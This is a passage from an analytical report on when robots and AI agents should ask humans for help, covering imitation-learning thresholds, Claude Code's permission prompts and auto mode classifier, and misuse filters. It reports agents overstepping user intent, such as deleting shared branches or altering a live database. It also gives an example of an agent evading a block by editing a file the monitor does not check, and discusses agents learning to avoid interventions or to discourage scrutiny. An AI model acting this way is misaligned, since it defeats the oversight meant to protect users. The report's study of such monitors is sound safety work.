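On three simulated walking robots, with another trained program acting as the human supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger and performed at least as well. Its threshold for returning control to the robot was a tenth of its threshold for calling the supervisor on two of the robots, and half on the third. Because LazyDAgger's takeovers were longer, it reduced the supervisor's total burden with the third robot only if a switch took longer than 7.6 actions.

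The researchers also had a real robot arm smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric. A human was available to help, but the robot did no further learning.

| Ten attempts | No help | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Switches | – | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | – | 34 | 43 |

SafeDAgger's takeovers averaged little more than one action, too short to get the fabric past the difficult steps, while LazyDAgger's averaged about four. LazyDAgger's two thresholds had the same value in this test, so a gap between them can't explain the improvement. LazyDAgger probably did better because it compared the robot's action with the human's real one before returning control, while SafeDAgger relied on a prediction. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also uses one function for calling the human and another, which can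 use the human's action, for deciding whether to keep them in control.

Hoque and colleagues set LazyDAgger's thresholds by hand. They started at the level where about 20% of the initial data counted as unsafe, then raised the threshold for calling the supervisor to reduce switching and lowered the threshold for returning control to lengthen takeovers. They had to repeat the experiment for each adjustment, which used more of the supervision the method was meant to save.

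### Setting thresholds from a target rate

To avoid this tuning, the same group let the supervisor choose how often the robot should call, in Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues' *ThriftyDAgger* (2021). The algorithm has six steps:

1. Several copies of the robot's policy train on different samples of the demonstrations. How much their proposed actions disagree is the novelty of a situation.
2. Another model estimates the chance that the robot will reach its goal from a given situation. The risk is one minus that chance.
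3. The supervisor picks a target rate, such as 1% of steps. The novelty threshold is the level that only 1% of the situations visited so far exceeded, and the risk threshold works the same way.
4. The robot calls the human if either threshold is exceeded.
5. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk is below the median for past situations.
6. After each attempt, the models retrain on the new data.

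Measuring novelty alone would miss situations that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. In a simulation of that task, the robot succeeded on its own in 73 of 100 attempts after training with both measures, and in 49 after training with either one alone. The table compares ThriftyDAgger with other methods, including HG-DAgger, which lets the human decide when to step in. The middle columns show averages per successful training attempt.

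| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone afterwards | Success with help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 of 100 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 20 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.5 | 20 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 44 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers but used more than twice as many human actions as any other method in the table, so part of its advantage may come from having more training data. The target rate limits how often the robot calls the human but not how long the human stays in control. With a target of 1%, the human was in control for about 42% of the steps in successful attempts. The robot also called in nearly 2% of steps, 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, because the 1% target applied to each measure separately.

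A target intervention rate is like a false-alarm budget, but it also counts warranted interventions. Hoque and colleagues suggest a higher rate during training than in normal use, which fits the rule above. They also suggest a lower rate at night, when fewer people are available.

A company with many robots also has to decide which one gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave each robot a priority score and sent free supervisors to the highest-scoring ones, for a minimum time so that they didn't keep switching. The best version usually helped stuck robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of getting stuck. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, robots using this method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of supervision as those using other methods, but the lead was small in a test with four real robot arms and two people. Ranking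 robots can't provide more supervisors when most of a fleet asks for help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout.

### Should the human or the robot decide?

A human who decides when to step in has to watch all the time, which gets harder with more robots. In the *ThriftyDAgger* study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger, they only watched and took over when they saw fit, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average. With ThriftyDAgger, where the robot decides when to hand over control, the robots completed 9.2 tasks with fewer takeovers, and the participants played a card-matching game between takeovers. But letting the robot decide doesn't guarantee a better result, since SafeDAgger also does this and interrupted people 22 times per session, while its robots completed only 3.0 tasks.

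A robot can't ask for help with a problem it fails to detect. In both of LazyDAgger's failed attempts at folding fabric, the robot didn't ask for help, although its action would have been very different from the human's. Humans may notice such problems, but often late. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that in real takeovers, the robot's latest action was about as good just before the takeover as at other times. People stepped in after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. Experiments with a simulated supervisor who reacts to each bad action may therefore make human oversight look faster than it is.

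A robot can also learn from the timing of a takeover, even if the human's correction is poor. RLIF, a method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises, treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the robot learns to avoid whatever led to it. The human then only has to recognise trouble. Given the *Q-OIL* results, though, the mistake may have come well before the takeover.

It is harder to learn from the times when a human did not step in. *MILE* (2025) models the decision as depending on what the human expects the robot to do, how bad that would be, and how much effort it takes to intervene. If intervening is difficult, people do it only when the robot is about to make a large mistake, so their inaction doesn't mean they approve. If it is easy, they may intervene constantly. Each supervisor therefore has their own intervention threshold, and a robot that ignores it will misinterpret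 the data.

A robot that learns only to avoid takeovers may stop doing its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives the example of a lander, which can avoid an emergency stop either by landing safely or by never approaching the ground. Similarly, the shielded robot rarely reached its buttons once penalties were high enough. RLIF worked well when the supervisor's stops were informative and less well otherwise. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* proposes combining the stops with the task knowledge already in the robot's original policy.

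### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

The success rates from 2021 come from small neural networks trained on a few dozen demonstrations, so they are a poor guide to what robots can do now. Choosing a threshold is still a problem, and recent work often uses conformal prediction. This method sets the threshold from a sample of past cases, with a margin that depends on the sample's size, so that the error rate in new cases stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee holds only if the new cases resemble the sample.

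*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide which situations an expert should label. The method measures how far a situation is from those the expert has already labelled, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of situations in early trial runs exceeded it. In simulation, it needed up to 96% fewer labels than DAgger and up to 65% fewer than earlier selective methods, and performed at least as well as the expert. The robot requests labels only after an attempt has ended, so it never interrupts the expert, but the labels come too late to prevent a failure in that attempt. Because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns, conformal prediction's guarantee is only approximate.

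Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead set the threshold by how often the robot fails whole tasks. They studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. An added component predicts how far the model's next action is from an expert's, and the robot asks for help when the predicted distance exceeds the threshold. The researchers run the robot on test tasks with each candidate threshold and keep the candidates for which the results are convincing evidence that the failure rate is below the limit. From these, they pick the one at which the robot asks for help least often.

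The evidence has to be strong because each additional threshold tested is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate, there are ten candidates, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of approving any threshold that exceeds the limit. With 100 runs per threshold, a candidate passes only if the robot fails at most 9 times. With 1,000 runs, the robot can fail up to about 167 times. Some of these runs end in real failures, so the method suits simulators and repairable mistakes better than situations where a failure could do irreversible harm.

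In simulation, the robots met their target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set, and in the twelfth they succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%. The targets were a modest 65% to 80% for most tasks and 35% to 40% for the longest ones. One model asked for help in 49% of its steps, which raised its average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so the threshold triggered requests at moments when help was more useful. But the expert providing the help was another trained model, and few people could help a robot with half of its steps.

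Firouzkouhi and colleagues advise against recalculating the threshold as the robot learns. Their threshold marks a fixed share of situations as unfamiliar, so recalculating it would keep the robot asking for help at about the same rate however much it improved. Liu and colleagues do recalculate theirs, using fresh test runs each time the robot adds the expert's corrections to its memory, and their robot asked for less help over time. They set a limit on failures, and a more capable robot can stay within that limit with less help. A designer who wants the robot to become more independent can therefore fix either the threshold or the acceptable failure rate, but should not keep resetting the threshold to mark the same percentage of situations as unfamiliar.

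### Asking when help would be useful

A robot may also be uncertain for different reasons that call for different kinds of help. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot predicts the results of several possible actions, and a vision-language model judges which of them match the instruction. Conformal prediction turns these judgments into a shortlist. If one action remains, the robot performs it. If several remain, the instruction was probably ambiguous, and the robot asks a quick question, such as which of two holes the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the human to take over and learns from the correction. A question takes much less human effort than a takeover, so it makes sense to ask one at a lower level of risk.

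*Assistron* (2026) limits takeovers to grasping and releasing objects, which its designers consider the steps most in need of a human. The robot hands over control only if its gripper is near an object and its model predicts that the gripper is about to open or close. Requiring both reduces false alarms. ThriftyDAgger instead calls the human if either of its two measures is high, which reduces misses.

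*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from people working with a real robot. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot exploring an outdoor area while they also checked the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked if it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10. In the third, it used a policy trained on simulated missions to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human would add.

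| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, in square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust rating | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The learned policy cut the number of alerts that achieved nothing from about nine per session to four, while useful ones fell only from about eight to seven. People found the work easier, and the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rule. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions, though ten minutes may be too short for fewer needless alerts to affect it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule was easy to understand because it responded to things people could see, such as the robot standing still.

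In simulation, they also tried a simple threshold rule, under which the robot asked for help when its predicted progress alone was low and the predicted usefulness of help was high. With simulated expert supervisors, the robot explored 8.3 square metres per alert with the fixed rule, 14.6 with the simple rule and 21.1 with the full policy. About half of the gain over the fixed rule therefore came from applying two thresholds to better measurements. The rest came from also considering later progress, which may mean waiting if the robot is likely to free itself.

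## Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent edits files, runs commands and uses online services to carry out a task its user describes in ordinary language. It asks the user's permission before some steps. The robots in the previous section asked for help when they seemed likely to fail, but a permission prompt usually depends only on the type of action, so harmless commands can trigger it as easily as destructive ones. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

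The threshold was this low because a single command can do irreversible damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from an internal incident log. One agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Each agent was trying to help but went further than its user intended.

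### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which Anthropic attributes to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Alarm fatigue in hospitals is a similar problem. By August 2026, the acceptance rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work.

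The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The 3% that users rejected doesn't show that they were careful either, since those commands might all have been harmless. The comparison with plans has a similar weakness, because people may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. Plans also give people more information than permission prompts do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format in use.

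Users can't always judge what will happen from the command shown in a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

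Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If a designer sets the threshold very low, users may therefore turn the prompts off entirely.

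Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

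### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval rates don't show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows which prompts were dangerous. For the study it published in August 2026, Anthropic therefore used commands known to be dangerous. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command didn't run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then tested auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, on the same commands.

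| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Unlike the hospital studies, this result is evidence that people miss a larger share of real dangers as alarms pile up. But fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. Testers still missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts alone would not have made them reliable.

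The design probably exaggerates how careless people are. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command deleted everything. However, knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Because every planted command was dangerous, the published comparison has no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode.

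People did much better in an independent experiment with a different design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails, over a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of these, compared with about 54% for automatic review by a model.

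Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They faced only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions instead of showing shell commands. More than a third of those prompts should have been denied, which may have given them more reason to keep looking for problems.

A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" instead of "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts for most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time.

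Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen different modes for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurred overall.

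### How auto mode decides

Auto mode spends little effort on most actions and more on the doubtful ones. Anthropic describes the following steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user has written. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
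2. Changes to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control keeps earlier versions and the user can review the changes.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the model still judges the action too risky, auto mode blocks it, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
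6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and calls the user.

Anthropic tested the fast filter alone and both checks together. It measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real actions by agents its employees were using. It measured the miss rates on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate, real cases | Miss rate, artificial leaks |
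|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check examines only the actions that the filter flags, so it can only reduce the number of blocks. It clears most of the false alarms, but also some harmful actions. The filter therefore has to be the more cautious of the two. Running the filter first also saves computing time, because only about one harmless action in twelve needs the slower check.

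Adding the reasoning check to the filter lowers the false-alarm rate by 8.1 percentage points but raises the miss rate by 10.4. By the likelihood-ratio rule, the filter alone is better only if a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm when one action in 1,000 is dangerous, or about 7,800 times as bad when one in 10,000 is. Anthropic does not publish the base rate, but a miss that wipes a company's database could easily be more than 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

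The 17% miss rate is also uncertain. It represents nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes oversteps that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

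### Why a false alarm costs little

An ordinary permission prompt stops the agent until someone answers. If the user has left for the night, one needless prompt can waste hours. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent keeps working and tries something else, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a needless prompt wastes an average of ten minutes and a needless block wastes 30 seconds, one-twentieth as long. If a miss is much worse than either, the threshold for blocking is also about one-twentieth of the threshold for prompting. A designer can therefore let auto mode block actions that would not be worth interrupting a person for.

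The limits on repeated blocks determine when the system interrupts a person. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would occur only about once in 16 million sets of three actions. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest either that the agent is persisting with something dangerous or that the classifier keeps misjudging the same harmless task. In either case, another attempt is unlikely to help, but a person can resolve the problem quickly.

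The limit of twenty catches problems that are more spread out, and the reasoning check makes it practical. With that check, the false-alarm rate is 0.4%, so an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit through false alarms alone. At the fast filter's rate of 8.5%, it would take only about 235, and long sessions would often end up waiting for the user.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, a company that uses it, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work. However, at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, so the 10% figure doesn't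 show how many blocks were warranted.

Letting the agent try again also has a risk, because its second method may be no safer than the first and may avoid the check. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which auto mode blocks a command to cancel a computing job that the user had not asked to cancel. If the agent instead deletes the job from a list stored in the project folder, the change counts as an ordinary file edit and goes ahead unchecked.

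### An outside test with an 81% miss rate

Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as deleting old branches or cancelling old jobs. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that the key did not permit, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 that it did permit, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

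Part of the problem was that auto mode does not check edits to project files. These edits made up 93 of the changes, and 51 of them were harmful. Among the 160 changes that the classifier did examine, the miss rate was still 70.3% and the false-alarm rate rose to 31.9%.

Auto mode blocked almost the same share of harmful changes (19.0%) as of permitted ones (19.8%), so on these tasks it did no better than blocking at random. In the bell-curve model, this means the two peaks coincide, and no cut-off can separate harmful changes from permitted ones. For example, auto mode was stricter when the task involved live systems instead of test ones, which lowered its miss rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised its false-alarm rate much more, from 9.2% to 34.8%.

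Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to different workloads and don't consider the figures contradictory. Their tasks put permitted and forbidden targets with similar names side by side. Most real work by coding agents, however, is plainly harmless, which makes a low false-alarm rate easier to achieve.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and on OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three automatic checkers missed between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. The paper's more specific explanation is that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that neither the user's request nor any earlier output had stated. For instance, some requests mentioned "the stale jobs" rather than "my stale jobs", but the answer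 key allowed the agent to cancel only the user's own.

When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again, both kinds of error fell.

| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, rules stated | False-alarm rate, original request | False-alarm rate, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
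| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Changing the cut-off could not have achieved this. A stronger model did not help much either. Codex and Qwen Code had slightly more misses with one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model returned a refusal instead of a verdict, and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on another set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

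The agents also behaved better when they repeated the tasks with the rules stated, attempting no forbidden actions in 384 runs. This suggests that asking the user one question about the scope of a vague request could prevent more harm than checking every command that follows. However, Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were always complete and correct. A real user may forget a rule or not know that it matters.

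The table compares auto mode's miss rates on different test cases. Anthropic changed the classifier between some of the tests, so not all of the differences come from the cases.

| Test cases | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real oversteps that someone noticed (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
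| Vague requests, newer version (Yang and colleagues) | 24 | 54% |
| Vague requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The fourth figure is especially uncertain because it is based on only 24 harmful actions. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of them the first time, then 10 and 16 when Yang and colleagues submitted them twice more.

Auto mode's miss rate for a given user depends on the mix of cases in their work. If a quarter of the harmful actions resembled those in the outside test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52 cases, auto mode would miss about 33%. The rate is probably near the bottom of the range for someone who gives precise instructions in their own project, and may be closer to the top for someone who asks an agent to tidy up a system shared with colleagues.

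### A simulated reviewer who tires

A classifier can also choose which actions a person should review. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modelled how many actions a classifier should send to a reviewer who gets more tired with each one. The model uses 125 coding-agent actions, which Turan labelled as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system asked the reviewer about every action that scored above a cut-off.

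The first part of the model assigns a cost to each outcome.

| Correct label | Agent acts without asking | Agent asks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If every action is either safe or should be blocked, these costs set the threshold for intervening at a 2% probability that the action should be blocked. The risk scores were rarely accurate enough to establish that the probability was below 2%, so with a reviewer who never made mistakes, the policy with the lowest cost was to ask about almost every action.

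The second part replaces this perfect reviewer with one who tires. After ℓ prompts, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts they can answer before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, they catch every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan counted how many dangerous actions got through, either because the agent didn't prompt for permission or because the tired reviewer approved them.

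| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking the reviewer to approve 64% to 72% of actions was safer than asking about all of them. The remaining actions had the lowest risk scores, so most were probably safe. Asking about them would have caught few additional dangerous actions and left the reviewer more tired when the next one came up. The earlier worked example has the same trade-off.

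This result comes from a simulation, and Turan states that its shape follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), another simulation, found that the ranking of policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the important ones.

The percentages are not a guide for real systems either. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous or needed approval, far more than in ordinary coding, so a real agent would probably do best by asking about a much smaller share. The simulation also leaves out the recovery a real reviewer can get from taking a break.

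Anthropic's experiment gives some support to Turan's assumption that reviewers tire, but not to the assumption that they start out perfect. The testers' blocking rate fell by about 70% over a session, while the simulated reviewer's reliability falls by up to 80%. But the testers' blocking rate was only about 17% at the start, below the 20% reliability that Turan used for a completely exhausted reviewer.

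Both parts of the model also depend on labels that people might dispute. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing each of three reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. A prompt that is a false alarm for one user can be warranted for another, so a single threshold may not suit everyone.

### What oversight does to the overseer

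In Turan's model, fatigue lasts for one session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the longer-term damage is worse. People who let an agent do most of the work get less practice at it, so they become less able to judge whether the agent's next action is right. Some may never learn the skills.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A tool that turned ten quick approvals into a permanent rule could keep allowing actions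 the user never properly considered.

The argument about skills is plausible, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. It doesn't establish how quickly people supervising a coding agent lose the ability to spot a dangerous command. Nor does it establish the feedback loop, which is a prediction about what training could do.

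Its proposed remedies are easier to test. They include grouping related actions so a person can review them together, enforcing breaks, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Another is to plant known errors in the agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic used much the same method in its experiment. An employer who did this routinely could measure each reviewer's miss rate on real projects and reduce the number of prompts when that rate rose. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this would be a form of workplace surveillance and managers could misuse the results.

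Auto mode makes lost skill a more pressing concern. Its users see far fewer prompts, so they should be less fatigued when one appears. But a prompt that follows three blocked actions is likely to be harder than average, and it may reach someone who has not looked at a command for hours. Anthropic's testers answered prompts throughout their sessions, so the experiment can't show how well people handle a rare one.

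### From code to other apps

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Version 2.1.283 made it the built-in starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

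The August figures come only from Claude Code, and some of the reasoning behind auto mode applies less well elsewhere. Auto mode can skip the check on edits to project files because version control keeps the earlier versions. An email to a customer can't be taken back once it is sent, so a miss may do much more harm. Everyday requests such as "sort out my inbox" may also be as vague as the ones in the outside tests.

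Some companies already treat such actions differently. Vorwerck describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. At Gusto, one engineer turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, although in its own experiment people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. The advice makes most sense for someone who reviews a few actions closely, in a system they know and have reason to protect.

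## Chatbot misuse filters that switch to a weaker model

A chatbot's misuse filter protects other people from the user, unlike auto mode, which guards against mistakes by the user's own coding agent. Such filters matter most in fields like computer security and virology, where the same answer can help a defender or an attacker. Most people who ask about these subjects mean no harm, so a chatbot that refused them all would be useless for their work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a filter that has a less capable model answer flagged requests.

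### What can follow a flag

The filter is a classifier, a separate AI model that looks for signs of misuse. Anthropic calls its classifiers constitutional because it trains them on examples based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the chatbot reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

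A flag can lead to a refusal, an answer from a weaker model or human review. It can also lead to a second, more accurate automatic check, as in auto mode. Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers use such a check, and the user never notices a flag that it clears.

A filter can use a lower threshold when its response is milder. Suppose that answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and that a needless switch to a weaker model is a tenth as bad as a needless refusal, because the user still gets a decent answer. Suppose also that switching prevents only 90% of the harm, because the weaker model still gives an attacker some help. Comparing expected losses with these invented figures gives the following results.

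| Probability that the request is harmful | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.001% (1 in 90,000) | Answer normally |
| About 0.001% to 0.09% | Switch to the weaker model |
| Above about 0.09% (1 in 1,100) | Refuse |

If refusal were the only option, the company should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeded 0.01%. With a weaker model available, it should switch to that model at about 0.0011% and refuse only at 0.09%. It would then interrupt more people but turn fewer away.

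The calculation depends on how much weaker the second model is. If switching prevented only half the harm, it would be the best response only between about 0.002% and 0.018%. Anthropic now uses Opus 5 for flagged biology requests but the older Opus 4.8 for flagged hacking requests, possibly because it considers Opus 5 too good at hacking. The weaker models have their own filters, so a plainly harmful request can still be refused.

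Claude's apps switch models automatically, but developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, they get refusals for flagged requests, at a threshold that makes more sense for switching to a weaker model.

### The filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which lacked some of the filters, was for a small group of security organisations. At launch, Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user got a notice.

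In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers much more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, are routine for security professionals but look the same as an attack.
- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as scanning public systems, tend to help defenders more.
- **Benign uses** include fixing known bugs, analysing logs and responding to an attack.

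Anthropic wants to block prohibited and high-risk uses. The filter also blocks a large share of low-risk uses and some benign ones, because Anthropic added what it calls a safety margin, which lets a request through only if it looks clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic also considers what an attacker could do without Fable. It tries to stop Fable from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but lets it look for flaws that those models can also find. In the expected-cost rule, L is then only the harm that Fable's answer adds.

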